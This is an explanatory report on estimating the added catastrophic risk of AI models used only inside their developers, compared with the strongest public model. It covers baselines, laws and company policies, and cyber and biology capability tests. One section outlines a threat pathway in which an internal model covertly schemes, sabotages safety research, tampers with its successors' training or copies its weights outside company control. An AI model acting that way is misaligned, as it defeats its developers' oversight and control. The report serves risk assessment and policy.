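# Measuring the added catastrophic risk of AI models used inside a company, compared with the strongest public model

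## Why a model used only inside a company is compared with the strongest public one

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model by the staff and computer systems of the company that developed it. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time) usually use a new model internally for weeks or months before they offer it to customers. Engineers write code with it, researchers run experiments with it, and safety teams look for ways to make it misbehave. Some models may never reach customers. Until a model is released, the company has a tool that nobody outside has, and this may raise the chance of a catastrophe. Definitions of "catastrophe" vary. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts harms such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of financial damage.

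Researchers define internal deployment more or less broadly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report, reserves the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system has to be doing real work, which separates deployment from development. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts a model that the company already sells, if the company runs it internally with more capability, wider access or fewer safety filters. This broader definition suits risk estimates better, because a company can sell one version of a model and use a more dangerous version internally. A public model is one that anyone, not just a few selected partners, can download or use through an ordinary product or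 programming interface.

Absolute risk is the whole risk that remains once safeguards are in place, meaning refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Marginal risk is what the internal deployment adds to a baseline, which is normally a world that has only the strongest public model:

marginal risk = risk with the internal deployment − risk in the baseline

An internal model is compared with the strongest public one mainly because a decision about the internal model can only remove the risk that the internal model adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an AI-related catastrophe is 1.0% with only public models and 1.2% once a company starts using a stronger model internally. The absolute risk is 1.2%, and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. If the company switches its internal model off, the risk falls back only to 1.0%, because people can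 still misuse public models.

Uplift, a narrower quantity than marginal risk, is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with stated other resources such as a search engine or an older model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that people often call studies of marginal risk "uplift studies". But marginal risk also depends on how many people can use the model, what they want to do with it, and how much damage follows if they succeed. A model that gives a lot of uplift to twenty closely watched employees may therefore add less risk than one that gives a little to everybody.

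### How an internal model differs from a public one

The most obvious difference is capability. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally in February 2026, was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the company's previous risk report. According to its system card (the technical document a developer publishes about a model), it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws with no fix yet) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

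A model can also be more dangerous inside the company because it has weaker safeguards. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with requests without the released product's refusals. They have good reason to do this, since testers can't measure a model's knowledge of virology if it refuses to discuss viruses. Delaney and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to measure how much it helped people with virology protocols, compared with one group using Opus 4.6 and another using no AI. A later pair of Anthropic products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, shows how much can depend on safeguards alone. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant blocks lifted and is available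 only to trusted partners.

An internal model can also have privileged access, meaning permission to reach the developer's code, training systems, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or security controls. Kwon and Casper give the example of Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic can configure to work on its own private code and infrastructure. An internal research system might also be able to start training runs, whereas a public chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers. Before widespread internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), to be more confident that the model would not damage internal infrastructure.

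Unlike capability and safeguards, access is a property of the deployment, so a company could give a public model the same permissions as its internal one. One dispute about how to choose the baseline is whether it should include that possibility.

### How long the gap lasts

Delaney and colleagues write that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. OpenAI's own documents support a gap of about that length, but they describe testing and improvement more than everyday use by staff. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), training finished in August 2022, and OpenAI evaluated, adversarially tested and adjusted the model for about seven months, until its launch in March 2023. OpenAI says elsewhere that it spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. An early version with minimal safety measures gave more detailed guidance on harmful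 and illegal activities than the launched version did. So for part of that period, OpenAI had a model that was stronger and had fewer safety measures than anything it sold.

Anthropic made a first version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. It released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, and said it did not plan to make it generally available, so the public still had no access after the announcement.

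There is little public information about other models. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could establish only that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access three weeks before release. The model may have been in internal use for longer. The *International AI Safety Report* states, "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of the most advanced systems only internally, possibly for the systems' entire service life. They argue that if a model can do the work of scarce AI researchers, the company may gain more by keeping it than by selling it. Delaney and colleagues add that selling it would help competitors do the same research faster. This forecast is based on commercial incentives, and Mythos Preview doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic held that model back over what attackers could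 do with it. Mythos Preview does show that a company will finish a very capable model and decline to put it on general sale.

### Three pathways to harm

In January 2025, most company safety policies concentrated on testing a model before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) challenged that emphasis. Testing before release makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but METR argued that merely possessing a powerful AI model or using it in-house can endanger people who are not customers. It compared this to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict precautions apply long before there is any product, and urged developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues published a longer analysis that concentrated on loss of control and on the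 power a company could gather unnoticed. Both works reason from how companies could use such models, without trying to measure the resulting risk. Together they describe three pathways to a catastrophe.

An employee or contractor could use the internal model to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon, perhaps with a version that never refuses a request. Someone inside or outside the company could also steal the model's weights and run it without safeguards. METR noted that a company can stop misuse by its staff by ending internal use, but the risk of theft persists for as long as the weights exist and security is imperfect.

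In the second pathway, the model itself takes the harmful action, even if no person intends harm. A model may pursue goals its developers did not intend, and may do so covertly, which researchers call scheming. With enough access, it could sabotage safety research, interfere with the training of its successors, or copy its weights to computers outside the company's control.

The third pathway is faster AI research. A company that uses its best model to build the next one may reach dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time for its own safety work and for governments to respond. Anthropic's version of this threat covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The danger can arise even if the staff are honest and the model does exactly what they ask, because it comes from what the research produces and how quickly. Stix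 and colleagues add that the company could accumulate enough power along the way to disrupt democratic institutions.

### Where the comparison comes from

The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through a debate over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In early 2024, the US agency preparing a government report on these models had just published more than 50 questions for public comment, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute. Critics pointed out that the models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and defenders replied that the same information was already on the internet.

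Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed to settle such disputes by asking what risk open models add compared with closed models, existing technologies or some other reference point. A policy brief had already recommended this comparison, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on the subject. Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences that exist without them. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk open models add, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

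Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They cautioned that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open models raise the risk. They also worked through two cases. For automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, since attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use AI too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because users could adapt open models to depict a specific person and run them on a phone. The comparison can therefore count against a release as well as in favor of it. The judgment about software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview two years later casts real doubt on that assumption.

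### What changes when the model stays inside

Delaney and colleagues extended the comparison to internal use in April 2026, in a guide to the reports that new laws require. They recommend that a developer write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. For internal deployment, the developer should argue that the system poses no "meaningfully greater *marginal* risk" than public AI systems and other tools already do. This standard allows some risk and focuses the argument on the stronger capabilities, weaker safeguards and wider access that set the internal system apart.

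Some of the original reasoning also applies to internal models. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for hypothetical baselines, so an internal model can be compared with a world in which it does not exist. Other parts apply less well. An open-weight release reaches anyone and nobody can undo it, whereas a company chooses who uses its internal model, can monitor them, and can withdraw their access if something goes wrong. An internal model therefore has far fewer potential attackers.

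The larger change is in the kinds of harm. Kapoor and colleagues studied intentional misuse and set aside AI takeover scenarios in a footnote. Comparison with a public model is natural for an employee with bad intentions, because we can ask what that person could have done with the public model instead. It is much less clear what the public counterpart would be for a model that tampers with its successor's training, or for faster research, where the harm may arrive years later through models that don't exist yet.

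Secrecy also complicates the steps on defence. People can prepare for a capability they know about. METR's example was an image generator without restrictions, whose fakes would deceive more people if nobody knew that such images were possible. A secret model could therefore do more harm to each victim than the same model would after release, although METR conceded that secrecy also gives some protection. Outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, but for an internal model they depend on what the developer measures and discloses. Even for open-weight models, most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with a baseline, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

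Subtracting the baseline can also hide a gradual rise in total risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls a "boiling frog" scenario. If the company in the invented example releases its internal model and all the added risk goes with it, the baseline rises to 1.2%. The next internal model adds another 0.2 points, and in time the company releases that one too. After five such rounds the yearly risk is 2.0%, double the original figure, though no comparison showed an increase of more than 0.2 points. Better defences could offset some of this growth. But the *International AI Safety Report* concludes that companies or regulators must set a tolerable level of risk before judging marginal risk against it.

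## Choosing the baseline

In the invented example where an internal model raises the yearly risk from 1.0% to 1.2%, the 1.0% is assumed. Estimating it requires deciding which models to include in the world without the internal deployment, and that decision can change the result severalfold. The table extends the example to six possible baselines, again with invented numbers. Each baseline world contains the models in the left-hand column and all weaker models.

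| Baseline | Yearly risk in the baseline | Risk that the internal deployment adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 0% | 1.2 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 0.3% | 0.9 points |
| The best open-weight model | 0.7% | 0.5 points |
| The developer's own best public model | 0.9% | 0.3 points |
| Any developer's best public model | 1.0% | 0.2 points |
| The riskiest model that the developer has publicly analysed, released or not | 1.1% | 0.1 points |

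The same deployment adds between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points of risk, depending on the baseline. Each result is correct but measures something different. With no AI as the baseline, there is nothing to subtract, so the result is the absolute risk. With the models of 2023 as the baseline, the result is the risk added by several years of AI progress, of which the internal model is only the latest part. The right baseline for deciding whether to use the internal model is the strongest public model from any developer, together with all the weaker ones, because only that baseline describes the world the company would be in if it switched its internal model off.

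The developer's own best public model is a much easier baseline to work with, because the company can run it without refusals and knows how it trained it. It is also a more cautious choice. The strongest public model in the world is at least as strong as the company's own, so a comparison with the company's own model may overstate the added risk but, other things being equal, won't understate it. Delaney and colleagues use both baselines in the same guide. They want the safety case to compare the internal system with public AI systems in general, but they decide whether a system needs a report by whether it is riskier than anything the developer itself has released. A company that lags behind its competitors may therefore have to report on an internal model that is weaker than its competitors' public models. That seems reasonable, since the company may still have given the weaker model access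 to its code and training systems.

### Which version, and with what access

A baseline has to specify the version of the public model as well as its name, because the model's developer and its customers have different versions. Someone planning an attack may get more help from an open-weight model than from a stronger product with filters, since anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

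Suppose that a person with some training has a 25% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task with a company's internal helpful-only model. With the strongest public product, the chance is 5% as sold and would be 20% with its safeguards off, but only its developer can turn them off. With the best open-weight model, retrained to remove its refusals, the chance is 8%. (These numbers are invented too.) The internal model therefore adds 17 percentage points over the best option the person could otherwise use. If the company instead compared its model with the strongest public product, with safeguards off for both, it would find a difference of only 5 points, because it would be using a baseline that the person cannot get.

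For misuse, the baseline is whichever public model helps an attacker most once its safeguards are accounted for. This will often be an open-weight model, even if it isn't the strongest on general tests. An open-weight baseline is also more stable than a hosted one. A hosted model's developer can tighten its filters, and users can find new ways around them, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

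The baseline also depends on what access the public model is assumed to have. It could be the public model as the public uses it, or the public model doing the internal model's job with the same permissions. For example, suppose an internal research agent poses a yearly risk of 0.15 points through its own actions, and the best public model would pose 0.10 points in the same role. The internal agent then adds 0.15 points compared with having no AI in that role, but 0.05 points compared with having the public model there.

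The two figures are useful for different decisions. The smaller one measures the risk of upgrading an agent that the company would run anyway. The larger one is relevant to whether any AI system should have those permissions. The safety case that Delaney and colleagues recommend has to cover wider access, which favours the larger figure. A company that reports only the smaller one could widen its agents' permissions year after year, and each new model would still look like a modest change from the model it replaced.

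### Which baselines laws and policies use

Legislators and companies have chosen quite different baselines, sometimes several in one document.

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, mostly addresses absolute risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or very large financial damage. But the definition excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is any general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size.

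California's exclusion covers only information that is available from a source other than an AI model. A model that repeats a textbook's explanation of how to make a toxin therefore creates no catastrophic risk in the law's sense, but the exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot or a small open-weight model that runs on a laptop. In effect, California compares the model with a world without modern AI, so a company cannot excuse dangerous output by pointing out that other AI models produce it too.

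The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model carries out a cyberattack unsupervised or escapes its developer's control. Even for information, its scope is debatable. A model that assembles a protocol from a hundred papers, or works out why a particular experiment failed, arguably gives its user something that no library offers in similar form. The baseline also isn't completely fixed. On a plain reading, a web page is a source other than a foundation model even if its author copied the text from a chatbot, so the exclusion could grow as AI-written material spreads.

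The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) takes another approach. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, and the experts who led the drafting describe the code, in a statement that accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and then owes less outside testing and less publication. The comparison has three conditions:

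- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for instance in architecture, behaviour or safeguards, that would foreseeably raise the risk materially.

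Developers must also leave a safety margin for what they don't know. The code compares individual versions of models, so a developer cannot assume that its helpful-only version is as safe as the product it sells. The last condition covers differences such as the helpful-only version's missing safeguards.

Under the code, a public model can serve as the reference only if it was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or if its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The company making the comparison must also know the reference model in detail. The code presumes this knowledge when the company developed the model itself or has all the necessary information about it, including the weights. A competitor's closed model will therefore rarely qualify, even if it is the strongest public model. The baseline under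 the code is usually one of the company's own models that it has already assessed.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains at least two more baselines. One of them, which is tied to a date, is in the threshold for models that could help a well-funded team develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if the team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

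Without a baseline date, a model could fall below the threshold even though its weaker predecessor had crossed it. Suppose that a model released in 2026 can replace the specialist. In 2027 a team could use that model instead of recruiting someone, so a stronger successor would replace nobody and would fall below the threshold when measured against the latest public model. The company's threshold for known weapons has no such date. A model meets it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but the comparison is not specified.

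The other baseline is the set of models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. A new internal model needs a new analysis if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all models in that set. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, under which risk reports would cover internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. By July, the policy instead compared internal models with those in earlier risk reports.

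With the newer test, the company doesn't have to repeat an analysis for every similar model. But the baseline can rise when the company publishes a document, even if nobody outside gains access to anything new. Suppose Anthropic publishes an analysis of an internal model that is riskier than all its public ones, and a month later starts using an equally risky model internally. The published analysis already covers that level of risk, but the second model still adds risk to the world. The newer test is therefore a sensible way to decide whether there is anything new to report, but it cannot measure marginal risk.

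### Two meanings of "marginal"

So far this report has used "marginal" as Delaney and colleagues do, to compare internal models with public ones. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" for a different argument, that its own systems look relatively less risky given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This compares one developer with the rest of the industry. The two meanings are easy to confuse because Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier version of Anthropic's policy to support their own standard.

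Comparing a company's internal model with the strongest public model can give the opposite answer to comparing it with other companies' internal models. If two companies have equally strong internal models, both well ahead of any public model, each adds considerable risk compared with the strongest public model. But each can also argue that its own model changes little, because the other company has one just as strong.

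The case for subtracting a competitor's risk is weaker for internal deployment than for public products. An attacker whom one company turns away from its public product can go to a competitor, so one company's risk can replace the other's, and subtracting it has some justification. Risks inside the companies mostly add up. If one company's model sabotages its safety research, the damage occurs however careful or reckless the competitor is, and if both companies guard their model weights poorly, thieves have two targets.

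Anthropic's broader reason for looking at the whole industry is that if one company paused to install safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to bring its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. The current version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so its argument depends on a forecast about competitors, and the company would benefit from continuing development.

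The policy limits this argument. Anthropic promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for every threat, whatever competitors do, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is small. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to go ahead, it must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

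If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy cannot approve the risk report by themselves. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that the company briefs regularly and that can request outside reviews, must also explicitly approve it. Williams and Freund summarise this rule as applying whenever a decision relies partly on marginal risk, but in version 3.4 partial reliance triggers only the extra analysis. The company itself judges when "partly" becomes "major", so the rule's effect depends a good deal on how candidly the company describes its own reasoning.

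According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that keeping a promise to pause alongside such an exception would have tempted the company to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. On balance they prefer the new policy, which is more open about its conditions, though they expect that dropping the promise makes the deployment of unacceptably risky models more likely.

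A company whose internal model is clearly ahead should be the least able to use the industry argument. Anthropic accepts this for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it commits to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. A company can test the models its competitors sell, but their strongest models may also be internal, and it will often have to guess how capable those are.

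### The strongest public model changes with the domain and the date

The strongest public model can differ by domain, so an internal model's added capability depends on which public model is the baseline. Suppose public model A scores 80 on a test of cyberattack skills and 50 on a test of virology, public model B scores 60 and 70, and a company's internal model scores 75 and 65. The internal model adds capability in virology compared with model A, and in cyberattacks compared with model B. It adds none on either test when compared with the best public model in each domain.

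Since an attacker can use several public models, it is usually right to compare the internal model with the strongest public model for each risk. Delaney and colleagues list separate tests for biological and cyber capabilities, so that each capability can be compared with public models separately. The European Commission's code also applies its reference models risk by risk, so a model can be an acceptable reference for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. A ranking by general ability can help to find candidates, but it may place a heavily filtered product above the open-weight model that an attacker would choose.

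"Public" must be defined with the same care. If Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners had counted as public, the model would have become its own baseline and its added capability would have fallen to zero, although almost nobody had gained access. Legal definitions don't always help. Under California's law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A release to partners for defensive security work would probably count as deployment, but it would barely change the baseline because it changes only the partners' opportunities to do good or harm.

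The baseline can also change while a company is using its model. Mythos Preview was used only internally for 42 days, long enough for a competitor to release a new model. If an internal model scores 70 on some index and the best public model scores 60, the gap is 10 points. If a competitor then releases a model that scores 64, the gap shrinks to 6. The internal model is no safer and its safeguards are the same, but attackers now have a stronger public alternative.

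Internal models change too. Delaney and colleagues observe that they evolve through short-lived variants and experimental changes, and that small improvements in capability and tools can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the company assessed. An estimate of marginal risk therefore applies only to a particular version of the internal model, compared with particular public models on a particular day. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a fall in the reported difference came from better safeguards or from a competitor launching a stronger model.

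### Does the baseline ratchet upward?

The main objection to any moving baseline is the "boiling frog" problem. In the earlier example of it, every model added a fixed 0.2 points. The total grows much faster if each model adds a fixed proportion. With a 20% increase every time, the risk after n models is

risk after n models = starting risk × 1.2ⁿ

and 1.2¹⁰ is about 6.2. A yearly risk of 1.0% becomes 6.2% after ten models, although no model was more than 20% riskier than its predecessor.

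A limit on the size of each step helps only a little. Suppose a company refuses any model that adds more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. The first six models pass, because the sixth adds just under 0.5 points. The seventh would add 0.6 and fail, but by then the risk has reached 3.0%. After that, the company can keep adding 0.4 points at a time indefinitely.

The calculation assumes that with each release, all the added risk becomes part of the next baseline. This is most plausible for open-weight models. A hosted product with good filters passes on less of the risk of misuse, and the danger that a model will sabotage its developer's training runs doesn't pass to the public. The factor of 6.2 is what a step-by-step rule would permit, not a forecast.

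Within those limits the objection is sound, but it applies more to one way of using marginal risk than to measuring it. If the public models in the example carry a yearly risk of 5.2%, that risk remains even if a company doesn't deploy the tenth model. The 1.0 percentage point that the tenth model adds is the correct estimate of the risk the company can prevent by not deploying it. The mistake is to conclude that the total risk is small because each of the ten differences is small, or to treat each difference as acceptable because the last one was.

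Subtracting the baseline risk can be misleading when a company's own releases have raised the baseline, because the company can then claim credit for adding little to it. The company may be unable to avoid the risk from a competitor's product, but it could withdraw or restrict its own hosted models. The baseline should therefore exclude the company's earlier releases when the question is how much risk the company is responsible for, rather than how much one more model would add.

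A fixed-date baseline stops the ratchet. Measured from the start, the ten models in the example have added 5.2 points, and no later release can make that figure smaller. Anthropic's reference to the models of 2023 has this advantage, and so, to a large extent, does California's exclusion of AI sources. But the comparison gets harder to carry out over time, because companies retire old models and it will become difficult to find test participants who haven't gained skills from newer AI. A fixed date also attributes to the latest model everything that its predecessors contributed, so the comparison is little help in estimating what switching off that one model would achieve.

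An absolute ceiling on risk is more effective because it can stop risk from rising through a chain of small steps. The *International AI Safety Report* calls for a tolerable level of risk, which amounts to a ceiling. The European Commission's code combines a ceiling with its comparison to a reference model. Under the code, a model released since July 2025 can become a reference only after a full assessment has found its own risks acceptable. If a developer skipped parts of the assessment because its new model resembled an older one, it apparently can't use the new model as the reference for a third. This should break the chain, provided the developer doesn't also raise the level of risk it considers acceptable. The exemption for models already on the market is a weak point because it lets them serve as references without the full assessment.

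A ceiling is also hard to apply, because estimates of absolute risk are very uncertain and no single company controls the industry's total. If public models had already pushed the risk above the ceiling, a strict rule would forbid an internal model that added almost nothing, perhaps even one that helped people fix software flaws before attackers found them. Some regulators may accept that drawback to get a limit that companies cannot argue their way out of. But only a body with authority over the whole industry could enforce a ceiling on the total. A company can keep to a ceiling on the risk it adds itself, although the total could become intolerable even if every company did so.

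Reporting both figures avoids part of this choice. A company in the tenth developer's position could state that the yearly risk is about 6.2%, that its internal model adds 1.0 point of this compared with today's public models, and that the total has risen by 5.2 points since the starting date. A reader who saw only the 1.0 would miss the trend, and one who saw only the 6.2% might overestimate how much switching off a single model would reduce the risk. The figures still don't determine how much risk is too much. Anthropic's policy calls for both kinds of analysis but sets no numerical limit. It leaves that judgment to the company's executives, or to the board and the trust when the decision relies heavily on the comparison with competitors.

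## Measuring the difference in capability

After choosing a baseline, including the public model's version and the date, an analyst measures how much more the internal model can do. The most direct method is a paired test, in which both models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions and the analyst subtracts the public model's score from the internal model's. If nobody has run such a test, the analyst can fall back on general indices and trends over time. These take little effort to use, but they can miss a sudden jump in one dangerous skill.

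In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported a paired test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI does not say how many attempts Opus 4.6 finished, but it calls Mythos Preview the first model to finish, which implies 0 of 10 for Opus 4.6.

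Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 is close to the right comparison for marginal risk, because Anthropic already sold Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview was available only to its staff and selected outsiders. AISI also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten times, and it did worse than Opus 4.6, so the baseline was more than just Anthropic's previous model. However, AISI's account does not give the safeguard settings for either model, so refusals may have lowered one score more than the other. The network also had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

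### Running a fair comparison

A useful test resembles part of a pathway to harm. For biological risks, Delaney and colleagues suggest question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and for cyberattacks they suggest Cybench and CyberSecEval. Attacking a simulated network is closer to a real attack than completing separate exercises, because the model has to link dozens of steps. Trials with human participants measure more directly how much a model helps people. A model's ability to do AI research needs separate tests.

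The difficulty of the tasks matters as much as their subject. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking exercises, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well, according to UC Today, a trade publication. An analyst using only those exercises would have found almost no difference between the models, although only Mythos Preview could take over the whole network.

The size of the gap can also vary with difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had to attack real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and Sol on 14%, a gap of 49 percentage points. On the medium challenges, Astra succeeded on 30% and Sol on 15%, a gap of 15 points. Reporting the gap at each level is therefore better than reporting an average.

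Both models should have the same tools and budget and equally good elicitation (the prompting, software and training that bring out a model's best performance). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that in the original tests on The Last Ones, the models used a standard agent program with a set of hacking tools. The program condensed earlier work so that a long attempt could continue.

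Testing both models with the same small budget will tend to understate a new model's lead. In its April tests, AISI let each attempt on the network use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI adds in a later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. Scores at several budgets are more informative, especially if they include the largest budget that the company's staff could realistically use.

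Equally good elicitation is harder to arrange. A developer knows its own model well and may get more out of it than out of a competitor's, which would exaggerate the gap. Old scores for the public model have the same effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that people outside the company often find better prompts and tools soon after a release. A score from the public model's launch day may therefore be too low a few months later, so the analyst should test the public model again with current methods.

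Evaluators should test the internal model with the safeguards it has in actual use. If some staff can access a helpful-only version, the test should include that version, even if most staff use a filtered one. Evaluators should test the public model in whichever form would help an attacker most, as the baseline for misuse requires. They often switch off the safeguards on both models instead, which measures the difference in ability but not the added risk.

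A model's answers also vary between attempts, so each model needs several runs. AISI offers a tool called optstop that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

The whole comparison needs repeating when the internal model changes. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report benchmark scores at every major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The update rule is more important, because Mythos Preview's 42 days of internal use before its announcement could have fallen entirely between two quarterly reports.

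### When a low score can replace costlier tests

Running every internal model through long simulations and human trials would be slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum describes a cheaper first step called a "relative capability assessment". A developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already assessed, and infers whether the new one could be riskier.

The comparison can support a finding of acceptable risk in two cases. In the first, the new model is clearly weaker than one that the developer judged safe even without safeguards. In the second, the new model is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe, and it will have similar safeguards. A helpful-only version can't meet the second test if the older model's safety depended on refusals.

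In a hypothetical example, a reference model scores 60 on a set of biology tests, and experts would start to worry at about 90. If a small internal model scores 45, and the evaluators have ruled out refusals and poor prompting as causes of the low score, further tests would probably add little. The developer might also accept a score of 63 without deeper tests, because even a large measurement error would leave the model well short of 90. But if the reference model scored 86 and the new model scored 89, the same three-point gain would call for deeper tests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small gains near a worrying level may reflect real progress towards it.

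The next step is usually a "bottleneck assessment", which tests for a specific skill that experts think attackers lack. If the model has every such skill the developer can identify, a "threat simulation" reproduces a large part of the attack. A new kind of ability, such as extended reasoning or operating a computer, may need separate testing even when benchmark scores are low. Developers can also decide in advance how large a gain will trigger deeper tests, which makes it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result.

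For internal deployment, this shortcut is most useful for minor variants and small specialised models. A company's new flagship will usually outperform every model the company has already assessed, so it won't get a low relative score. The method also carries over any mistake in the original assessment. The reference is a model the developer has judged safe, which isn't necessarily the strongest public model, so a good result can justify skipping further tests but doesn't provide an estimate of marginal risk.

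Average scores can also be misleading. The Forum points out that an attacker could combine models with complementary strengths, such as one that generates ideas and another that handles the practical details. An internal model that scores below the public ones overall could still supply the one skill they lack.

### The baseline and safeguards in later tests

The lead that AISI measured in April 2026 soon looked smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In AISI's later figures, GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview.

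By June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had reported the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that OpenAI had launched it anyway. An analyst who still used Opus 4.6 as the baseline would have overstated what Mythos Preview added. But the newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 attempts on the network, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5.

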